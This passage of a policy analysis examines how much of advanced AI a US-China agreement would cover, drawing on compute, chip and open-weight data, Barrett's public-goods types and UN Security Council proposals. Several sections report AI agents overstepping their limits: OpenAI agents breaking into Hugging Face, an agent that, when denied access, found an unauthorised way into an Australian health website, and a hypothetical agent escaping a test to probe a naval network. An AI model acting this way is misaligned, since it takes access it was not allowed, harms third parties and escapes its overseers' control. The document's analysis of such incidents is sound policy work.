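An older count of known computing clusters put the two countries' combined share higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of cluster performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure. Based on both counts, 80% to 90% seems a safe estimate of the combined share.

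Smuggling is the largest known gap in the data. Analysts usually express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

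Smuggling affects the race between the two countries more than it affects how much advanced AI an agreement between them would cover. If a chip recorded as being in Malaysia is really in Shenzhen, the two countries' combined share is higher than recorded. But Beijing would have to find the chip before it could enforce a rule on it, and the owner has good reason to hide it.

Counting compute by location also understates Washington's influence. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including data centres abroad. The United States could regulate part of the remaining 18% through its owners, and could also use the export rules that apply to its chips overseas. However, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so chips that a Brazilian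 start-up rents from Amazon would count as American.

### Developers

A US-China agreement would cover nearly all of advanced AI if one counts only the companies at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index of AI capabilities since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

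Other countries have a slightly larger share in a wider count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The United States and China account for 80 of those 89, or 90%, if Hong Kong is counted separately from China. "Notable" is a broad category, since a model can qualify by being cited often by other researchers.

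The writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained all seven of the models with the highest estimates.

These results all draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Epoch has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones. The national labels are also rough. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so a model with authors in several countries can count more than once. A label also doesn't always show which governments could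 enforce a rule. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and British law applies to the people who work there.

### Chips and the machines that make them

The two countries control much less of the manufacturing. A typical AI chip begins as a design by Nvidia in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC etches the design onto silicon wafers, using extreme ultraviolet light machines from the Dutch company ASML for the finest patterns. Stacks of fast memory come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Factories in Taiwan then package the parts together.

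TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, though some of its production moved to the United States in 2025. No other company sells machines like ASML's, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. Epoch AI found that memory grew from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025. Japan supplies materials and tools for several of these steps. An unsigned chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, lists Japanese firms' share as 55% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns on wafers.

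If coverage means the share of advanced AI chips made on the parties' own soil, a US-China agreement would cover only a small part of production. China cannot yet make enough chips to change this. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

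The United States has more influence over the chip supply chain than its share of manufacturing suggests. American companies design most of the chips and make many of the machines used to manufacture them. ASML also builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The US government can use these dependencies to block sales, but they would not enable it to produce the chips itself if Taiwan stopped making them.

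### Open-weight models

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two countries' share is high by this measure too. ORF Middle East describes an AI "duopoly" in which the United States supplies proprietary models and China supplies open-weight ones. The largest of these Chinese models, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was released by the Beijing start-up Moonshot on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably overstate how well Kimi K3 compares with the US models.

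American companies release open-weight models too. Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released the day before Kimi K3 came out and which has about a third as many parameters. Both governments would therefore have companies to restrain, but China would give up more. The Decoder reports that researchers see the generous Chinese licences as a strategy to speed up adoption worldwide.

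### When a small group beats a pair

Whether other countries need to join depends on what the agreement restricts. If it restricts the release of frontier models, the US and China are enough for now because their companies build those models, and adding the Netherlands would contribute almost nothing. If it limits who can obtain advanced chips, it would be hard to make it work without four other governments.

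The United States has already needed other countries' help to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. It limited sales alone in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China some comparable machines. Washington therefore pressed both governments to join in, and each introduced its own controls in 2023.

| | What it supplies | What it could add to an agreement on chips |
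| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Almost all fabrication and packaging of leading AI chips | A count of chips as they leave the factory, with the names of the buyers |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory | A check on that count, since memory sales limit how many chips anyone can build |
| Netherlands | The only extreme ultraviolet machines | Warning of a new advanced factory long before it makes a chip, and control over spare parts |
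| Japan | Wafers, photoresist and factory tools | A way to slow a factory that operates outside the agreement |

None of the four countries would add much to the pair's share of compute. They would contribute records of where chips go and could refuse to supply anyone who stayed outside the agreement. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated national shares from trade records, so governments with the factories' own sales data could presumably do much better. A small group works better than a pair when the extra members control a step in chip production that outsiders cannot replace. Adding France for its data centres would not meet that test.

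Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and neither Beijing nor Washington recognises it as a state. One precedent is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in January 2002, weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". The group could also take reports directly from TSMC, which would avoid the question of Taiwan's status but leave Taiwan's government without a say.

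China would also have to accept formal roles for governments that have been denying it equipment. It would probably ask for access to chips or machines in return. Some American analysts want a different group. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see a brief opportunity for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and a coalition with that aim would leave China out.

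### How coverage shrinks

Most of these figures describe the most advanced AI at a given time, but many risks come from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to find a serious flaw in widely used software. Each year, developers need less compute to reach that level because training methods improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of improvement. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and modelled a model's capability *C* as

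*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much capability grows with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *C* stays fixed, ln *F* has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. That divides the number of operations by about six.

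If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, after *t* years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ. The figures below convert this into hardware, assuming a 90-day training run on H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of their maximum) and cost about $31,000, the 2025 price.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days | Price of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
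| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $170 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | $28 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $5 million |

Large technology companies and some governments can afford a billion dollars' worth of chips. After two years, a well-funded start-up, a large university or a ministry in a middle-income country could afford the chips needed. About 760 chips, the number at which the November American export rule begins to apply, could then finish the run in about three and a half months. The computation needed to reach the same capability would also have fallen close to 10²⁴ operations, the limit at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training, and would fall below it about seven months later.

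Better hardware lowers the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in algorithms, this would cut the cost to about $17 million after two years. The paper concludes that to detect training at a given level of capability, inspectors must monitor more and more compute over time, or a great deal from the start.

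The two countries' large share of compute offers less protection here than it seems to. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, other countries host about 3 million, enough for nearly 100 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. After two years of better algorithms, the same chips could do more than 3,000 equivalent runs. Most of these chips are used for other work, and many belong to American companies, but an 82% share would not stop a capable developer elsewhere from assembling the 900 chips that one such run would then need.

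### What the estimate assumes

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families of models, all made by Meta, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an earlier estimate of about threefold.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
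| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 years |

The direction is the same in every row except the first, and a ten-year agreement would face the problem at any plausible rate. The method also assumes algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of training. Ho and colleagues suspect the gains may be larger for big runs than for small ones, but lacked the data to check. If they are right, the requirement would fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

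The example also assumes that latecomers learn the better methods. Frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, which would slow latecomers down. But a latecomer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and so may need less compute than the table suggests. AI systems that take over research could speed up the whole process.

### Why the frontier may stay with the two

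Better algorithms can help a developer in a third country catch up with an old capability, but the leaders use them too and also keep training larger models. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a leader who uses 10²⁶ operations today would use about 1.8 × 10²⁷ in two years. Someone who then repeated today's result would need less than a six-hundredth as much.

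Growth at that pace may not last. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The top companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Their lead over latecomers would then keep widening, but more slowly.

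Forecasts do not show other countries' share of total compute growing much either. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%. That leaves about 69% for the United States, so the two countries together would have about 84%, much the same as now. The two governments could therefore keep control of the newest models for years while losing control of each capability as it gets older.

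A third country could still reach the frontier if it concentrated its compute in a single project. The Gulf states have the money and energy for a very large data centre, but for now they depend on American chips and therefore on American licences. A training method that needed far less compute would do more to weaken the two countries' control, especially if its inventors published it.

### Copies already released

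People can use open-weight models without training their own. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so a small company could run the model on one machine. With some further training, the company could also remove safeguards that Moonshot built in. The Decoder reports that the licences for current Chinese flagship models put almost no limits on modifying or redistributing them.

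A new US-China agreement would have almost no effect in other countries on what people can already do with models released for download. The two governments could order websites on their own territory to delete the files, but people elsewhere would keep their copies and could share them. Users can also improve an old model with new tools and more training, so it may become more dangerous after its release.

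An agreement could still cover capabilities that no open-weight model has yet, though perhaps not for long. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be longer for the capabilities that worry governments most. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

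If Washington and Beijing restricted training but let open-weight releases continue, a new capability might therefore spread beyond their control within a year. If they also stopped their companies from releasing the weights of models with that capability, outsiders would have to train their own. In the worked example, a developer with 5,400 H100 chips would have to wait a year for algorithms to improve enough, and one with 900 would have to wait two. Restricting open-weight releases would give the two governments more time than any other measure considered here, but China's companies would lose their main advantage abroad. The restriction would also work only until a developer in a third country released the weights of a comparable model.

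## Which AI problems two governments can solve and which they cannot

The United States and China control most advanced AI, which gives them a lot of power over some AI problems but little over others. If one of them invented a reliable way to test a model for hidden dangers, every country could use it. But if both stopped criminals from ordering the DNA of a deadly virus, the criminals could still try a supplier in a third country.

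The economist Scott Barrett sorted shared problems similarly in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods. These are benefits, such as the end of a disease, that reach everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them.

### Whose effort decides the result

Barrett's main types differ in whose efforts matter:

- **Single best effort.** One capable country can solve the problem for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid.
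- **Weakest link.** The result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox could spread again from any country that still had it, so health workers had to stop it everywhere, including Somalia, which had the last natural case in 1977.
- **Aggregate effort.** Contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Mutual restraint.** Countries have to refrain from something that each may be tempted to do, such as testing nuclear weapons.

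Barrett also described coordination problems, in which countries gain from using the same standard, as they do for measuring time.

The first three types have simple mathematical forms, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out in 1983. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* countries, the result is the maximum, the minimum or the sum of those efforts. Suppose two large countries can each contribute up to 40 units of effort, and eight small ones up to 2.5 units each.

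| | Result | Only the two large countries act | All ten do what they can | Share the two achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best effort | max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Aggregate effort | *x*₁ + … + *xₙ* | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Weakest link | min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |

If seven of the small countries joined, the sum would rise to 97.5, but the minimum would still be zero. The large countries can help with a weakest-link problem by paying for the others' efforts, if the others accept the help.

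Mutual restraint is harder to put in a formula because it depends on countries' temptation to break an agreement as well as their capacity to do so. When a single breach harms everyone, it resembles a weakest-link problem, but only among the countries able to commit the breach. A pact between two countries therefore includes every country it needs to as long as only those two have the capability.

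### Misreading an AI incident in a military crisis

During a standoff over Taiwan, an AI agent built by an American company might escape from a test and start probing the network of a Chinese naval base. The base's defenders might trace it to American servers but not know whether anyone had sent it. Through the incident channel, Washington could tell Beijing which company built the agent, what task it had, which internet addresses it was using and when the company would shut it down. The defenders could then check whether the activity stopped at that time.

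The two governments can handle this problem of mutual restraint without anyone else. But Washington can only use the channel to warn Beijing about incidents it knows of, and it depends on companies to report them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions over five days. Five days is long enough for officials to make a call if someone alerts them. A law requiring companies to report such incidents within hours might therefore improve the channel more than any agreement between the two governments.

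The other side also has to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack might claim a malfunction too, so technical details that the defenders can check are more convincing than reassurance.

A crisis hotline helps only if the other government answers. The Center for American Progress recommended an "AI red phone" while acknowledging that the two countries have a mixed record with hotlines. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

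Seven states besides the US and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The nine form 36 pairs, and the US-China channel covers one. Many of the other pairs are allies or have no serious quarrel, but India and Pakistan could easily misread an AI incident. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, although the two armies had a hotline.

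A small group, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could agree on a common form for warnings and use it with the other four nuclear-armed states. A body open to all states could do little in the first hour of a crisis. It could agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, but the UN's Global Dialogue excludes military AI.

### Racing to build more capable systems

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning fits a standard example from game theory. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is for the United States.

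| | China slows down | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and score 2 points each, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can solve it if each side can detect cheating and penalize the cheater by more than one point.

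In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio, of the UN's scientific panel, called the race "a race where everyone loses", since a country that builds a system nobody can control has won nothing. If so, the table's payoff of 4 for racing alone is too high. If it were 2.5, each country would prefer to slow down as long as it expected the other to do so, and the agreement would need to reassure both sides more than punish cheating.

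Much of the argument about a pause depends on whether leaders care more about winning the AI race or avoiding a catastrophe. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), fits the first view. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing may be closer to the second, because the Communist Party wants to stay in power and a rogue AI could cause chaos across China. It also suspects that the party fears a hasty American company more than its own developers. This is a reasonable guess about Chinese thinking. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much as a means of competing that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

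Companies also race each other within each country. Bengio told the Council that companies could choose to slow down, but that governments should not count on it. Sam Altman promised the same meeting that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had announced a slowdown earlier that month, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

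For now, the two governments could turn such promises into rules for nearly every frontier developer. A small group that included the chip-producing countries could make it harder for a new developer to build frontier systems. A universal agreement would matter more once other countries could build comparable systems.

### Safety research and the tools to check an agreement

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Once someone publishes a method, any developer can use it, so this is close to a single-best-effort problem. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and on controlling models. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide. In that case, the United States would not need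 an agreement before publishing.

Companies have reasons to withhold some safety research. A study of how models evade monitoring may help someone who wants a model to evade it, and some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help competitors. One country's best research helps other countries only as far as its companies are willing to share it.

One country can invent a tool for verifying an agreement, but everyone who faces inspection has to accept it. An American laboratory might invent a device that records how much training a data centre does, but Beijing would suspect that it also spied on the data centre, and Washington would suspect the same of a Chinese device in Texas. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design, and preferably build the device together.

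The two countries have some common ground. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 US and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and graded how far the passages on AI risks and governance agreed. On risks, they found at least moderate overlap in every major category except privacy, and strong overlap on users' access to information about AI systems. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office, and about two thirds were Chinese. The results are probably a better guide to which topics researchers could discuss than to what either government would now sign.

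A small group of countries with testing institutes could run the same tests on the same models and compare results. A universal body could help other countries apply the methods, for instance by checking whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Swahili. This help matters because the use of safety methods is partly a weakest-link problem, in which a developer that ignores the best research can still cause a serious accident.

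### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Biology laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Careful suppliers compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If one matches, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities. AI makes this screening more important because a model could help someone with little training work out what to order and what to do with it.

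In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), published after the May summit in Beijing, one contributor saw a "small but genuine possibility" of early US-China agreement on DNA screening or model safeguards. Both governments want to keep terrorists from making biological weapons, and neither would give up much of its lead in AI by agreeing.

Screening DNA orders is only partly a weakest-link problem, because the risk from one careless supplier depends on what the others do after they refuse an order. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen. If they only refuse suspicious orders, a patient buyer can try all ten and get the DNA. If they also tell the police, and the buyer does not know which supplier is careless, the first order has a 90% chance of leading to an investigation. The United States and China both have major suppliers, so they could do a lot by requiring screening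 and reporting at home.

A buyer could still split a DNA sequence among several suppliers so that none of them recognises it. To catch this, American and Chinese companies would have to compare orders, which would mean sharing customer information even though neither government trusts the other. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA on site, so the rules would have to cover the manufacturers of those machines.

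Adding the European countries with large suppliers would extend screening to more of the market. The remaining suppliers could be anywhere, so the UN is most useful for reaching them. The Security Council could require every state to mandate screening, as it required controls on weapons materials in Resolution 1540. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so a deal between them would remove two of the five possible vetoes. Many states would need money and trained staff to enforce screening, and the two powers could provide both.

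Models have the same weak link, since a developer in a third country could release a dangerous one.

### Accidents that harm other countries

Australia had no warning when an OpenAI agent got into the systems behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), nobody had asked the agent to break in. When the system denied its request for information, the agent found an unauthorised way to get it.

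The damage was slight. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* that the agent reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and that the government had since made it public, but he was alarmed that the agent had "scaled the fence" without anyone telling it to.

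OpenAI notified Australia of the breach on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. ABC News dates the breach to 18 July, 54 days earlier, but *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Kanchwala and Compton, 2026) dates it to June, which would make the delay at least ten weeks. Australian officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach the next day and announced an inquiry, which will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach.

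There had been other accidents of this kind. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of software that programmers share, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real systems during tests, according to Stanciuc. The harm adds up across developers, so preventing it is an aggregate-effort problem. The United States and China could prevent most of it by making their own companies contain their agents, but they have less reason to do so when the victims live elsewhere and cannot vote for either government.

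The incident channel does not cover Australia, and the country's alliance with Washington, which includes sharing intelligence, did not produce a prompt warning either.

An agreement like the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents might have helped. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and the United States and China both joined. If an accident may physically affect other states, a party must promptly notify them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would need a definition of an incident, a deadline, a duty on companies to inform their own government, and a contact point in every country, staffed day and night. It would rely more on honesty than the nuclear convention does, because Swedish workers detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow admitted to the accident, while Australia learned of the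 agent from the company that built it.

International law may already require some warnings. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, because Albania must have known the mines were there. A government that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking another country may have a similar duty to warn that country. How this duty applies to AI is unsettled, and it would not cover incidents that a company had not disclosed to the government.

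### Access, benefits and rights

Access to AI fits Barrett's classification least well, because a public good reaches everyone, while a company can choose who it sells a model to. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations for defensive work. ChinaFile reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency had received no invitation until shortly before the discussion, and that Chinese officials had sought access without success.

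The two powers could do a lot to widen access to AI by selling chips on easier terms, releasing more open-weight models and training engineers in poorer countries. But other governments would still depend on suppliers who could change their minds, so many also want a say in the terms. Wider access also conflicts with preventing misuse, because criminals can download the same open-weight model as a hospital in Kenya.

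AI often harms people's rights in ways that have little to do with frontier models, the United States or China. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection software that is trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnoses patients in poorer ones. Another example is the use of AI in European asylum systems, where an error could send someone back to persecution. An agreement between the United States and China would not govern how European asylum offices use AI.

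Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that for most countries the effects of AI will depend on how it fits into their existing laws and institutions. Each government can regulate that itself, but it has more trouble when an AI system's developer, its operator and the injured person are in three countries with different rules on who is responsible. Oweke wants the UN to help states agree on such questions, though it is uncertain whether the UN can.

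The United States and China are especially poorly suited to write rules on rights for everyone else. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between them on privacy, the one major risk category where this was the case. A group such as the Council of Europe can agree on stronger protections because its members already share a human rights court, but those protections apply only to the states that join.

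### What Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for

On 23 September 2026, Bengio, Altman and Amodei each brought proposals to the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that Altman described a need for cooperation among "countries who compete and don't always like each other very much". This phrase describes the United States and China well, but most of the proposals also concerned other countries.

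Several proposals called for restraint. Bengio wanted a collective agreement that no company or country would develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training or releasing it. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua. The United States and China could impose these limits on nearly all of today's frontier developers, but Bengio's agreement would cover every company and country. Bengio also asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance, which any government can require on its own.

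Amodei's proposal to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons addresses a weakest-link problem, so it needs every state to take part. He presented it as a narrow agreement that all countries could support, and he is probably right, since most have already renounced biological weapons under a 1972 treaty. Getting states to sign would be much easier than preventing a small group from using a downloaded model to develop a weapon.

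Two requests first require new technology. Amodei asked for systems to evaluate frontier models and verify states' commitments, and Bengio asked for technical methods that make AI safe by design, backed by international agreements. A single laboratory could make either breakthrough. Verification would then need the consent of the inspected countries, and Bengio's agreements would need developers everywhere to use the safer methods.

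All three wanted common standards. Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents, Altman for standard ways to measure capabilities and risks, and Amodei for standard tests for misuse and loss of control. These are coordination problems that two governments can make a good start on, because other countries gain from adopting a standard that the largest developers already use. The choice of standard still matters. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) describes an American proposal that covers only incidents that could affect national security. If the world counted only those incidents, the Australian breach might be left out, since the data was not sensitive.

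They also all asked for incident reporting. How many governments should receive a report depends on what it contains. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share newly found vulnerabilities. If 193 governments learned of an unrepaired flaw, someone would probably exploit it, so a small group should be told first and everyone else once a repair exists. Amodei's notification system for incidents significant to global security would need to reach any state in danger.

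Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, went further than the others on disclosure, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. His company had been the victim in July, and such records could have helped other potential victims prepare.

### When a problem changes type

Solving an AI problem can require more countries as AI capabilities spread. Suppose that each country able to build a certain dangerous model has a 95% chance of keeping it under control for a year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all *n* such countries succeed is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90% for two countries, 60% for ten and 13% for 40. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but a two-country agreement could fail this way even if both governments kept every promise. The two governments would have to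 bring in other countries before those countries gained the capability.

Better technology can also make a problem easier for two governments to solve. If AI can find and repair the flaws in widely used software, one laboratory's work could protect every organisation that installs the repairs. Criminals would then gain less from a careless developer's model, although a hospital with no technical staff might not install the repairs for months.

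The classification also does not identify who would be harmed by a solution. Barrett's examples of single best effort include geoengineering, in which one country might cool the planet but disrupt the rains that another depends on. An AI agreement could have the same fault. Suppose an escaped agent exploits an unknown flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use. Washington warns Beijing through the channel, both repair their own systems, and both keep the flaw secret because their intelligence agencies can use it. The risk of war between them has fallen, but every other country's hospitals remain exposed.

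The two governments could prevent this by promising to tell other countries once repairs were ready, and they could do so without admitting anyone else to the channel. Most other conflicts of interest are harder to settle that way. Pakistan, for example, worries that a slowdown would keep the leaders in AI ahead.

| | The United States and China | A small group | A universal body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
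| Misread incidents | Can warn each other; cannot act for seven other nuclear-armed states | Can agree on a common form of warning; cannot make a rival believe it | Can define an incident; cannot manage a crisis by the hour |
| Racing | Can restrain nearly all current frontier developers; cannot hold back new ones for long | Can slow new entrants by controlling chip supplies; cannot replace a US-China deal | Can extend limits to future developers; cannot force either power to slow down |
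| Safety research and verification | Can invent and share methods; cannot make all developers use them | Can compare tests; cannot open either power's data centres without its consent | Can spread methods and train people; cannot match the leading laboratories |
| Misuse | Can police their own suppliers and developers; cannot close the gaps elsewhere | Can cover more of the market; cannot reach the last careless supplier | Can require controls everywhere; cannot enforce them without national staff |
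| Accidents abroad | Can make their companies contain and report agents; have less reason to protect others | Can share warnings among members; cannot protect outsiders | Can create a duty to warn any state; cannot detect what companies hide |
| Access and rights | Can supply models and chips; cannot decide fairly for everyone | Can set high standards for members; cannot speak for those outside | Can give every state a say; cannot compel companies to share |

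## Whether earlier agreements between rival powers became global

The United States and China can contain several AI problems today that will require other countries' help once more countries can build dangerous systems. Supporters of a US-China deal expect other countries to have joined it by then. They can cite Cold War rules that Washington and Moscow wrote and most of the world later accepted, but the two also made agreements that no other country joined. Comparing four agreements that spread with two that did not helps to explain the difference. For some of the four, other governments were already negotiating when the two powers struck their deal, so the deal may have hastened a global agreement without causing it.

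### A treaty that took twelve days

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest case of an agreement among a few countries that became nearly global. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada began talks on a test ban in May 1955, but could not agree on how to check for secret underground explosions. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that foreign inspectors would find out how much it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver.

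In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. Their pause did not bind France, which carried out its first test in February 1960, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 with 31 explosions in three months, and the United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

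In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. Governments could detect the other kinds of explosion from abroad, so they no longer needed inspectors, and the negotiators finished in 12 days. Kennedy (1963) explained in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

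Article III of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty opened it to all states (FCDO, 1964). India and Israel signed on 8 August, three days after the original parties, and more than 100 states had signed by the time the treaty entered into force on 10 October. By 2018, 125 UN members had joined. Most of them had no nuclear weapons to test, so they gave up nothing by joining, and they stood to gain cleaner air. In 1959, scientists had found radioactive fallout in American wheat and milk.

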